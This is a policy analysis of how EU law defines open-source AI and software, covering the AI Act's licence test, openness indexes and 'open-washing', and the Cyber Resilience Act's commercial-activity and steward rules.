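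The Commission is much stricter about licences than about disclosure. A company can keep its training data and methods secret and still qualify by publishing its weights under Apache 2.0 with decent instructions. A university that publishes its data, code and training records along with the weights does not qualify if it limits the model to research. Strict licence rules are a reasonable way to encourage reuse, but excluding the university's model, which is far more transparent than the company's, fits poorly with the claim in recital 102 that open models are highly transparent.

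### Changes since the April 2025 draft

Between April and July 2025, the text gained a list of disqualifying terms as well as the exception for safety restrictions. Under the April draft, a company with a clause like Meta's would have had to work out from the general definitions that it did not qualify. That draft did not allow providers to verify users, and it required access without any "other restrictions". It asked providers to publish supporting documentation clear enough to enable use, modification and distribution, but did not specify what the information on usage had to contain. The final version is stricter on disclosure and more explicit about commercial restrictions, while allowing providers more safety measures.

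The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but it does not appear to have revised them so far. In April 2026, its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentioned no new version. The *General FAQ* at that time specified a "truly free and open-source license" that allows the four rights without monetisation. It did not explain what "truly" adds or mention safety restrictions.

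The AI Office later published another set of questions and answers, including a section on open-source models. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a short report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, mentions no change to the licence test. According to CADE, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. If it handles doubtful licences the same way, other developers may not learn which safety restrictions it considers proportionate.

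## Measuring open-washing

Meta's critics accuse it of open-washing mainly because of its licence, but researchers who measure openness look mostly at what developers publish. They use checklists to record whether each model's developer has released the training data, code, weights and documentation, and under what terms. Much of this work goes back to Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

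### Fourteen dimensions of openness

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) divides openness into 14 dimensions. Five cover availability: the source code, the training data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from the later tuning that turns it into a chatbot. Six cover documentation: code documentation, architecture documentation, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a data sheet explaining how the developer collected the data. The other three are a packaged software release, API access, and the licence.

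Each dimension gets a grade of open, partial or closed, with a link to public evidence. Anyone can propose a grade, and an expert reviews it before publication. Open counts as 1 point, partial as 0.5 and closed as 0, and all dimensions have equal weight. On base training data, for example, the BigScience collaboration described BloomZ's sources in detail, while Meta said only that it had trained Llama 2 on "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

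Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers described them as open, and added ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. BloomZ, AmberChat and the Allen Institute's OLMo came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all had models in the lower ranks.

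Developers were least open about training data, and most models in the lower half came with only generic descriptions of it. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if releasing the weights were enough, but only a handful would if the developer also had to publish the tuning data.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suspect that companies withhold data to avoid lawsuits and regulators. Mistral presents its withholding as trade secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company saying it keeps its datasets and training logic proprietary. A checklist cannot show which motive matters more. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also concede that their grades for training data are fairly superficial, because even the most open developers tend to describe their data without sharing it.

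### The European Open Source AI Index

The two researchers now run the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that grew out of this work. On 27 August 2026 it listed 123 text systems, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, was first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, then BLOOMZ and OLMo. Research groups and non-profits made most of the top ten.

The best-known open-weight families ranked in the lower half. DeepSeek V3.2 was 74th, Kimi K2.5 82nd, GLM 88th and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, came last. Proton does not disclose the model behind it.

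Llama 4 ranked 86th, ten places above Mistral Large 3. The AI Act's licence test would reverse their order, because Mistral uses Apache 2.0 while Meta's licence excludes some users. Both companies withhold their training data, so the two models score similarly on most of the checklist.

Small differences in rank on the European Open Source AI Index don't mean much. In December 2025 its *Mistral Large 3* entry still cited evidence about Mistral 7B, a much older and smaller model, though the editors have since updated the entry. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 53rd in April 2026 to 74th in August. By August the website's filters listed 12 features instead of 14, without the software package and the API, which may explain part of the fall. The editors have also tightened the licence question. In 2024 a Responsible AI Licence earned full marks, but by December 2025 only licences approved by the Open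 Source Initiative did.

Artificial Analysis (2025) publishes a competing openness index, and no model had a perfect score when the index launched. The index grades each component from 0 to 3 and rescales the total, out of 18 points, to a score out of 100. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, training data accounts for up to 6 of the 18 points, or a third. In the Dutch survey, the two data dimensions made up a seventh of the total. A company that publishes everything except its data would therefore score noticeably lower on the newer index.

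### The Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, classifies a system as open source or not, rather than scoring it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that for a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the complete source code for training and running it.

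The "data information" that the definition accepts in place of training data must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the parts that are available, free or for a fee.

Critics object that a developer may withhold data it could lawfully share, and that nobody can check a description of data they can't see. Defenders point to privacy and licensing limits on full release.

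In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers took a position between the two. Their non-binding vocabulary reserves "Open Source AI" for models with published weights, code and training data, but accepts data information instead where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, notes that this exception is narrower than its own. The exception could still be wide, because developers who train on copyrighted web pages often have no right to republish them.

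The G7 vocabulary has three other labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the full training data without exception. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" covers the same materials under a restrictive licence.

The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, also uses classes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes the framework's division of model development into 17 components, each with suggested open licences. Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?* quotes the framework's definitions of the three classes. Class III, "Open Model", contains what people need to study, modify, redistribute and build on a model. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the complete code for training and testing. Class I, "Open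 Science", is for releases that outsiders can inspect at every stage of development.

### DeepSeek R1 on each yardstick

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, rates differently on almost every measure of openness. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence and explained its training methods, but did not disclose the data. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry lists the company's own licence agreement instead of the MIT licence. According to the entry, the company said only that the base model's data came to 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese and English, and that later training used about 1.5 million examples.

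| Yardstick | DeepSeek R1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class III, "Open Model" | Others can use, modify and build on it |
| Open Source AI Definition | Would fail | No detailed account of the training data |
| European Open Source AI Index | 66th of 123 | Open weights, but closed data |
| G7 vocabulary | "Open Weights AI" | Open licence, but no training data or full training code |
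| AI Act's test of openness | Probably passes | Licence grants the four rights; weights and basic information are public |

Smith and colleagues report the Class III rating. No official body appears to have ruled on R1, so the results for the Open Source AI Definition, the G7 vocabulary and the AI Act come from applying their terms. The index's editors call DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'", more open than some well-known rivals but too closed for a serious audit.

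These answers differ because people want different things from an open model. Someone who wants to run R1 on their own machine or fine-tune it can do so without the training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who use open models, and found that its members judge releases mainly by usefulness. They know they could never afford to retrain a large model. But a publisher who suspects that DeepSeek copied its books needs the training data, as does a scientist checking whether the model saw the test questions during training.

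### The reported survey of Chinese models

*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, April 2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models use permissive licences, only 12% disclose their basic training data, and 88% are accessible in the EU. The article presents this as an already visible violation of the AI Act. But it cites no survey or other traceable source for the percentages, doesn't give the number of models or explain how they were chosen, and doesn't define "basic training data". The percentages are therefore not good evidence of how Chinese developers behave.

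Even if the figures are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. The AI Act does not require a provider to release its training data to qualify as open. If 97% of these models have permissive licences, most of them probably pass the hardest part of the test. Availability in the EU is also unsurprising for models that anyone can download.

Chinese developers may well be breaching the separate duty to publish a summary of training content, which also applies to open models. In August 2026 AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, looked for these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* names MiniMax as the only Chinese provider whose summary the group could find, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies had recently released models. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page describes a related peer-reviewed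 study by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, which found that published summaries were often vague or incomplete.

Some of the missing summaries may not be due yet, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish them. A provider of a newer model is in breach if it has not published a summary, even if it calls the model open source.

### Three practices with one name

People use "open-washing" for three practices: releasing a model under a restrictive licence, leaving out materials, and making a false public claim of openness. A company can do one without the others, but Meta did all three with Llama 2, which it introduced as "the next generation of our open source large language model".

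Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, has a restrictive licence, but Meta's description of the model is not obviously false. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion among European open-source specialists, notes that the licence has commercial restrictions and that Meta advertises the model as "open-weight". That label is accurate in the ordinary sense that anyone can download the weights, though the G7 ministers would call the model "Weights Available".

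Mistral Large 3 has an open licence, but Mistral has published nothing about its training data. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". The index's editors also say they had previously got Mistral to use the more precise "open weights". A company that uses that term correctly deceives nobody, although critics can still complain that it publishes too little.

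The AI Act's test excludes models with restrictive licences. inno3 argues that the Act's definition leaves room for open-washing and gives Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples of supposedly open models with restrictive terms. Neither is a good example, because Llama fails the European Commission's licence test and Mistral released 7B-Instruct under Apache 2.0.

Providers can also fall short of open release unintentionally. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that a permissive label on a model or dataset may not confer the rights it implies, because the legal terms are in the licence files and notices. A provider who selects "MIT" from a menu but uploads no licence text may not have granted the rights that the AI Act requires.

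A release fails the test for missing materials only if the provider leaves out the weights or the information on architecture and usage. This requirement could affect small publishers more than large companies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) suggests that some people wrongly assume that uploading a model to Hugging Face qualifies them for the exemption, and it cites earlier research showing that fewer than half of the models there have a model card. Many of these models are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose, in which case their providers have no general-purpose duties to be exempted from.

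The exemption test does not consider whether a company publicly calls its model open source, so it does not address false claims. EU rules on misleading advertising might apply to such claims, but an authority would first have to decide what buyers understand by "open source AI". The G7 vocabulary could help with that, although it is not binding.

### Grading openness in law

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that lawmakers should treat openness as a matter of degree and assess its parts separately. A test based on licences gives lobbyists a single target. It also lets a developer put an open licence on the weights, the hardest part of a model to interpret, and get the benefits of openness while withholding the rest. They compare this to fair-trade coffee, whose standards weakened after large companies joined the movement. Under their proposal, regulators could turn a detailed assessment into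 bands like the EU's energy labels, or set a minimum score.

The analyst firm RedMonk also favours a spectrum, arguing that code is only a small part of an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines depend mainly on the licence, which is closer to what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared.

One objection to a graded test is that it is harder to apply. An openness score adds together things that have no common unit, unlike a fridge's energy label, which is based on measured electricity use. If every item counts equally, a peer-reviewed paper earns as many points as the base model's entire training set. Under the index's December 2025 questions, a company could earn about 4.5 of 14 points for two sets of model weights, a software package, an API and a partly open licence, while revealing nothing about how it trained the model.

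Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that companies can game such scores and expect corporate lobbyists to seek the most weight for the dimensions that are easiest to meet. A graded law would therefore move the lobbying from the definition to the weights. It would still need a cut-off, since a provider either has to write the technical documentation or does not. A developer can read a licence before releasing a model, but can't be sure whether a reviewer will call its documentation "partial". If the exemption had depended on the index, DeepSeek V3.2's fall of 21 places in four months could have changed the company's legal duties.

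This objection is strong against a single score but weaker against classes based on a list of materials. An official can check whether training code is public without deciding how many points to give it, though judging whether data information is detailed enough would still take expertise.

Lawmakers could also exempt a provider from each duty only if it has published the material that makes that duty unnecessary, without grading the release overall. A provider that has published how it trained and tested its model would not have to document this again for the authorities, while one that has published only weights and instructions would still have to document it. This would fit the AI Act's transparency rationale. However, companies that keep their training methods secret would lose most of the exemption, and some might respond by releasing fewer models.

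### Openness does not guarantee safety

None of these criteria assesses how dangerous a model is. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that disclosing training data makes a system safer because outsiders can audit it. Their best example is LAION, an open collection of images used to train image generators, in which auditors found pornography and misogynistic content. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also accept that fully open systems can cause harm, and that experts should examine some datasets privately before release, because publishing them could spread images of child abuse.

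An audit can improve the next version of a model, but copies of the current version remain in circulation. Publishing the data and training code may also make it easier for a well-funded group to rebuild the model without its safeguards. A higher openness score therefore doesn't mean that a model that can help with cyberattacks is safer.

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) argue more broadly that openness may not achieve its aims. They distinguish a release's properties, such as its licence, from what people can do with it and from the effects its supporters hope for. A licence may allow anyone to modify a model, but few people will if fine-tuning requires expensive hardware.

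Paris and Rismani illustrate this with an imaginary language model for a minority dialect. The developer releases the weights, code and data under open terms so that speakers can adapt the model. The speakers may still lack the money or expertise to do so, or may not know what "open source" means. Paris and Rismani borrow their approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it. They argue for what should be measured but offer no evidence from real releases, so they do not show that open models usually fail.

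The AI Act's openness test covers only the properties of the release. That is reasonable for deciding who has to write documentation, because officials can check a licence and a list of files. But someone has to test the model itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

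## Commercial activity and stewards in the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer's duties depend on how it earns money, as well as on whether the software has an open licence and public source code. Manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

Those duties are heavy for a small project. A manufacturer has to assess its product's security risks, design the product to address them, and keep technical documentation. It must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer confirms all this with the CE mark. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

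### The proposal of September 2022

The European Commission proposed the Act on 15 September 2022, nine months after the discovery of a serious flaw in Log4j. This free library from the Apache Software Foundation records what a program is doing, and very many commercial products used it. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the library. A handful of volunteers developed Log4j, and none of them had a contract with those companies.

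The proposal dealt with open source in a recital, which excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recital listed four signs of commercial activity: charging for the software, charging for technical support, providing a platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services, and using personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. It did not mention donations or non-profit organisations. A developer whose activity counted as commercial became a manufacturer, with the full set of duties.

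The reference to technical support worried developers most. Many give a program away and earn their living from support contracts with the few businesses that want help. Under the proposal, a developer with two such contracts might have had to put the program through the CE marking process for all its users, including the thousands who paid nothing.

Foundations had a similar problem on a larger scale. In a published analysis of the proposal, the Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based non-profit that hosts several hundred open-source projects, expected to have to document and assess each project separately for the CE mark, although it gave the software away. The Python Software Foundation looks after the Python programming language and runs the public repository for Python packages. In April 2023 it warned that it could become financially liable for any product containing Python code, even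 though it earned nothing from those products. It asked the legislators to exempt public repositories.

A group of industry bodies also objected that month. According to ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*, their main concern was that developers would become liable for vulnerabilities, which critics said would have a "chilling effect".

The foundations wanted the duties to fall on whoever sells the finished product. The seller earns the money, and only the seller knows whether a library will run in a toy or in a hospital pump. But a thousand companies that use the same library would each have to check it, while its developers could fix a flaw once for everyone. And if developers had been left out entirely, nobody would have had a duty to maintain a library as widely used as Log4j.

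### From employed contributors to a new role

In July 2023 the European Parliament's industry committee adopted a text that met some objections and created new ones. Support sold at cost would no longer count as commercial, nor would donations accepted without intent to profit. But recurring donations from companies would still count. The committee also wanted authorities to consider how the software was developed. A project would generally be commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and they or their employers could decide which changes to accept.

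Most large open-source projects depend on such people. The Apache Software Foundation admits individuals, not companies, to its projects, but many of those individuals do the work as part of their jobs. Apache publicly opposed the Act that month, and ITPro reports a second round of protest from other open-source advocates. The committee's rule would also have given companies a reason to stop their engineers from maintaining free libraries, since allowing it risked turning the libraries into regulated products.

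Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 30 November 2023 that dropped the committee's approach and added a role for organisations that sustain open-source software without selling it. The Regulation is dated 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 10 December 2024.

| Question | Proposal of 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does selling support make software commercial? | Yes, it is one of the signs | Only if the price does more than recover actual costs |
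| Do donations? | Not mentioned | Possibly, if they exceed costs and the recipient intends to make a profit |
| Do money or code from companies? | Not mentioned | Not in themselves |
| Do non-profits get special treatment? | No | Yes, if all earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives |
| Does hosting code in a public repository amount to supplying it? | Not mentioned | Not in itself |
| What is a foundation that sustains a project? | A manufacturer, or outside the Act | Usually a steward, with lighter duties |

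The most important change is in recital 18, which separates the development of open-source software from its supply. An authority deciding whether software is commercial now has to look at whether the supplier makes money from it, rather than at who wrote the code or who paid them.

### What counts as open source

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Act's official text, defines free and open-source software in Article 3(48). The licence must grant the same four rights that the AI Act requires, and the source code must be "openly shared".

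The sharing condition excludes some software that is under a free licence. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an assessment for the French free-software site LinuxFr, gives the example of a contractor who writes a program for one customer and hands over the code under a free licence without publishing it. The customer has all the freedoms the licence grants, but the program is not open source under the Act. A contractor who delivers it under their own name is therefore a manufacturer and gets none of the relief for open source.

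The Commission's guidance treats code that a company shares only with paying customers the same way. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final version accepts code that is public either "upstream", in the project a product draws on, or "downstream", in a version derived from it. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes this wording because the industry group had feared that the definition would exclude established ways of sharing code.

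Because the definition is about source code, it is hard to apply to an AI model whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code private.

### The signs of commercial activity

The Act applies to products made "available on the market". Article 3(22) defines this as supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act explains what a commercial activity is only in recitals 15 to 18, which are not binding.

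Besides donations, recital 15 gives four signs that apply to all products, open source or not:

- charging a price for the product;
- charging for technical support, unless the charge only recovers actual costs;
- intending to monetise the product in another way, for instance by providing a platform that earns money from other services;
- making use conditional on processing personal data, unless the only purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

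The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published for consultation in March, gives examples of the last two. A free, open-source VPN app is commercial if its publisher uses it to sell access to extra servers. A free fitness tracker is commercial if people must let the publisher process their data for targeted advertising in order to use it. The draft treats selling individual features the same way as selling the whole program.

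Recital 18 then narrows the test for open-source software, which is commercial only if its manufacturer monetises it. Regular releases and funding from companies that use the software do not make it commercial. A component that other manufacturers build into their products counts as made available on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. Under recital 20, hosting software in an open repository does not in itself amount to making it available on the market, which largely answers the Python Software Foundation's concern.

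The rule for non-profits is more generous. Under Recital 18, a non-profit's development of open-source software is not a commercial activity if the organisation is set up to spend all earnings after costs on non-profit objectives. The draft guidance applies this even to direct monetisation. In its example, a non-profit publishes a free browser and earns money from deals with search engines. It has not placed the browser on the market if the earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives.

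This goes a little beyond the recital, which refers to developing software, not to selling access to its users. The browser also poses the same security risk whoever owns it, yet two browsers with the same number of users and the same income could fall under very different rules depending on their owners. The legislators evidently wanted to protect foundations, and the limit on how a non-profit may spend its earnings makes the rule harder for companies to exploit.

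### Hard cases in the Commission's guidance

The final guidance of July 2026 is not binding, but the national authorities, which enforce the Act, are likely to follow it. The Commission has approved the content but will formally adopt it only when all language versions are ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

Hundreds of people may have written parts of a project, so an authority first has to find out who is responsible for it. Orrick explains that responsibility lies with those who publish the software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution, whom programmers usually call maintainers. Someone who sends in corrections is a contributor and has no duties, no matter how many the project accepts. According to the March draft, technical permission to change the code is not enough to make someone responsible, because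 many projects give it to people who have no say over releases.

This protects employed contributors and their employers. A carmaker whose engineers improve a free library does not become the library's manufacturer, although the carmaker remains responsible for cars that contain the library. An IT firm that installs someone else's free program on a customer's server is also not responsible for the program unless the firm substantially modifies it.

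When a developer sells support, the Commission looks at whether people have to pay to get the software. If anyone can download it for free and buy support separately, offering that support does not put the software on the market. In one of the draft's examples, the author of a free command-line tool also sells training and does not take on a manufacturer's duties. In another, an operating system has a paid version that includes technical assistance, and its publisher is a manufacturer, at least for that version.

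The Commission is more lenient here than recital 15, under which charging more than cost for support is a possible sign of commercial activity. On the Commission's reading, a company could give away a database program, make a large profit from optional support and still not count as the program's manufacturer. The Commission relies on recital 18 and argues that the company monetises the support, not the software. That is a reasonable way to reconcile the two recitals, but a court could also find that a company whose whole business is supporting its own free program is monetising the program.

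The draft is somewhat more lenient with individuals. It allows a person to sell support bundled with the software if the price only recovers costs, and it counts reasonable living expenses as a cost. A programmer who lives modestly on one project can therefore charge for it without counting as a manufacturer.

Donations raise a similar conflict with the wording of recital 15, which lists accepting donations in excess of costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. It also says that donations accepted without the intention of making a profit are not commercial. The Commission gives more weight to intention. Orrick reports that a donation link on a website does not show an intention to profit, even if the money exceeds the product's costs. The draft explains that donations fluctuate, so a project may collect more than it needs one year and less the next.

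A donation can in effect be a price. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher makes its source code public but gives ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes only to donors. The publisher has placed the software on the market, because most users need those things and can get them only by paying. Offering exclusive benefits that go beyond "community perks" may also count as placing software on the market, as may fundraising organised to generate a steady profit.

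### Who is a steward

Without a further rule, a large foundation that never charges for its software would have had no duties under the Act, however many products depended on its code. The legislators therefore created the open-source software steward. A steward has to meet every part of the definition in Article 3(14):

- It is a legal person, such as a foundation, an association or a company. An individual cannot be a steward.
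- It is not the manufacturer.
- It aims to give systematic and sustained support to the development of specific open-source products.
- The products are intended for commercial activities, such as use in other companies' products.
- It ensures that the products remain viable.

Examples of sustained support in recital 19 include hosting the source code, running the platform on which developers work together, and governing or steering the project. Regular funding or code contributions from companies that build a component into their products are enough to show that the component is intended for commercial use.

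A legal person must apply the definition to each project separately. A foundation that hosts fifty projects may be the steward of the thirty it actively sustains and have no duties for the rest. A company that writes a library for its own products and publishes it free of charge may also be a steward, and the draft guidance treats this as an ordinary case.

The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance does not expressly exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. The definition of a steward should already exclude most of them, since occasional help is neither systematic nor sustained and rarely keeps a project viable. However, the examples in recital 19 are broad enough to worry a company that only hosts a project's code, and an express exemption would have removed the doubt.

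### What a steward has to do

Article 24, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, requires each steward to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. The policy must promote secure development and effective vulnerability handling by the project's developers, and encourage them to report vulnerabilities voluntarily. It can reflect how the steward is organised, so a small association does not need the same procedures as a foundation with fifty employees.

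A steward must also cooperate with national market surveillance authorities when they ask it to help reduce a security risk, and give them its policy documents on request. These duties apply to every steward. Its reporting duties depend on what kind of support it provides, which the March draft divides into three levels:

| Support the steward provides | Exploited vulnerabilities | Severe security incidents |
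|---|---|---|
| Only non-technical help, such as managing a brand, organising events or collecting donations | No duty to report; should pass what it learns to the maintainers | No duty to report |
| Also the technical infrastructure, such as code repositories or signing keys | No duty to report | Must report incidents that affect the product's security |
| Also engineering work, such as reviewing code or managing releases | Must report those it becomes aware of | Must report, as above |

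The grading follows from what each steward is likely to know. An association that only organises conferences has no servers for attackers to break into and no engineers to study a flaw. If attackers break into the servers a foundation uses to build a program, they could insert malicious code into every copy, so the authorities need to hear about a break-in quickly.

Most of a manufacturer's duties do not apply to a steward. A steward does not have to carry out a conformity assessment, guarantee security updates for a fixed period or ensure that the software meets the Act's security requirements. It is not allowed to use the CE mark for the software it supports.

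Article 64(10) also exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the Act. The version published in 2024 mistakenly exempted them only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article. This left out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines, including those for failing to report exploited vulnerabilities. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the reference to paragraphs 2 to 9. An authority can still order a steward to correct a breach.

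This makes the steward's duties hard to enforce against an organisation that ignores them. Fines probably would not have helped, because many foundations have small budgets, and one that feared a fine could stop supporting a project, which would leave the software less secure. However, companies can also be stewards, and even large ones are fully exempt from fines.

### A paid and a free edition of the same program

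Companies often publish a free "community edition" of a program they also sell. The Commission treats the two editions as different products even if their code is almost identical. Orrick confirms that, under the final guidance, the free edition does not count as placed on the market, and a company that offers both has a steward's duties for the free one.

Suppose a company in Ghent develops a database program. It publishes a free edition under Apache 2.0, with all the source code in a public repository. A paid edition costs €3,000 a year and adds automatic backups and technical support. Other companies regularly contribute code to the free edition and build it into their own products.

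The company publishes both editions and controls their releases, so it is responsible for both. It is the manufacturer of the paid edition because it charges for it. From December 2027 it will have to assess that edition's risks, prepare the documentation, attach the CE mark and provide security updates throughout the support period. The company does not ask users of the free edition for money or personal data, and does not use it to sell other services. But it sustains the free edition, which is intended for commercial use, so it is that edition's steward. As steward, it needs a cybersecurity policy, and it has both reporting duties because it employs the engineers and runs the servers.

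In March 2028, attackers start exploiting a flaw in code that the two editions share, and the company learns of it at nine on a Monday morning. It must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday, a fuller notification by nine on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company must report on both editions, but the law requires it to deliver the fix only to users of the paid one. It risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its turnover if it fails to do so, but it cannot be fined for failing to report on the free edition.

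Because the editions share code, the fix will probably reach both groups in practice, but users of the free edition have no right to it. If the company reserved security fixes for paying users in order to win more customers, it might also lose its status as a steward. The draft guidance treats requiring a donation for current versions or security updates as charging a price, and the same reasoning would apply to a subscription.

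An individual who offered the same two editions would have no duties for the free one, since only a legal person can be a steward. She would still be the manufacturer of the paid edition.

A router maker in Porto that builds the free edition into its routers has to check the program with due diligence. It might look at the program's record of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run its own tests. If it finds a flaw, it has to inform the company in Ghent, fix the flaw in its own routers and share the fix where applicable. The router maker does not become responsible for the database program itself, but it is responsible to its customers for the security of the whole router, including the parts it got for free.

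In this way, the Act closes much of the gap left by exempting free components. It does not help a hospital that downloads the free edition and runs it on its own servers, because the hospital gets the software directly from the steward, with no manufacturer involved.

### Can a manufacturer also be a steward?

Fermigier doubts that the Act's wording supports the Commission's position on community editions. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which could mean that a company that manufactures any digital product cannot be a steward. The French text has "autre que le fabricant", or "other than *the* manufacturer". This allows a company to manufacture one product and be the steward of another, but Fermigier reads it as barring a company from holding both roles for the same program. All language versions have equal force. Fermigier concludes that the guidance goes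 further than either the English or the French wording, and that the Commission could revise it.

The Commission can fairly reply to the French version that, if a company's paid and free editions are different products, the company is not the manufacturer of the free edition it supports as steward. The strict reading of the English version is also hard to reconcile with recital 19, which includes businesses that develop and publish open-source software among the possible stewards. When language versions differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose and structure of the law, and both support allowing one company to hold both roles.

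The weaker step is treating two nearly identical editions as different products. If the Court rejected that distinction, the company in Ghent would be monetising a single program and could owe a manufacturer's duties for every copy, including the free ones. Companies with community editions have the most to lose from this outcome. If the Court accepted the distinction but ruled that a manufacturer can never be a steward, no duties would apply to the free edition, and the public would have the most to lose.

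### What has applied since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for severe incidents, a final report within a month of that notification. Manufacturers submit reports through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

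The duty also covers products that were already on the market. Fermigier notes that a manufacturer does not have to report a flaw in a free component if its product never runs the faulty code, and that small businesses face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. He adds that when the reporting platform launched, manufacturers had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files.

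Nearly everything else applies only from 11 December 2027, including the security requirements, the CE mark and all the duties of stewards. Until then, the Act is most likely to affect an open-source project when a manufacturer traces an attack to the project's code and asks for help. OpenSSF advises projects to prepare for such requests. It also expects most of the open-source community to fall under the steward rules, which is probably too broad because many projects belong to individuals or have no legal form.

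Some of the supporting material is late. In mid-September 2026 the EU had not yet published any harmonised standards, the technical specifications that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, but Fermigier found that none existed yet. Under such a programme, anyone could finance an assessment of a library, and manufacturers could rely on it instead of each repeating the same checks.

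### The foundations' verdicts

Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation and had been one of the proposal's main critics, said of the final Act that "in general, we are pleased with the outcome". He said the legislators had listened to the open-source community, and he singled out the recognition of stewards. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes him and reports that seven foundations, including Eclipse, Apache and Python, agreed to develop common security standards for the Act.

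The final text deals with each of the foundations' main objections, and the guidance resolves the remaining doubts about support and donations in favour of developers. In return, the foundations accepted the regulated role of steward, which was not in the proposal. They have since worked to define it. Eclipse founded a working group on the Act whose members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch, and heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the group's first white paper addressed open questions about stewards. Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* announced a second version after the March draft, covering dual roles and the need to decide a steward's status project by project.

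Large foundations have the resources for this work, but OpenSSF warned in June 2026 that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unprepared for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). This may do little harm to many of them, because individuals who do not monetise their software have no duties under the Act. But a small association or company that sustains a widely used library may be a steward without knowing it.

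Fermigier welcomes the protection for individual contributors but says the Act leaves open who will pay maintainers. Manufacturers must check the open-source components they use and report any flaws they find to the maintainers, but they do not have to pay the maintainers for responding to those reports.

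## Monetisation in the AI Act compared with commercial activity

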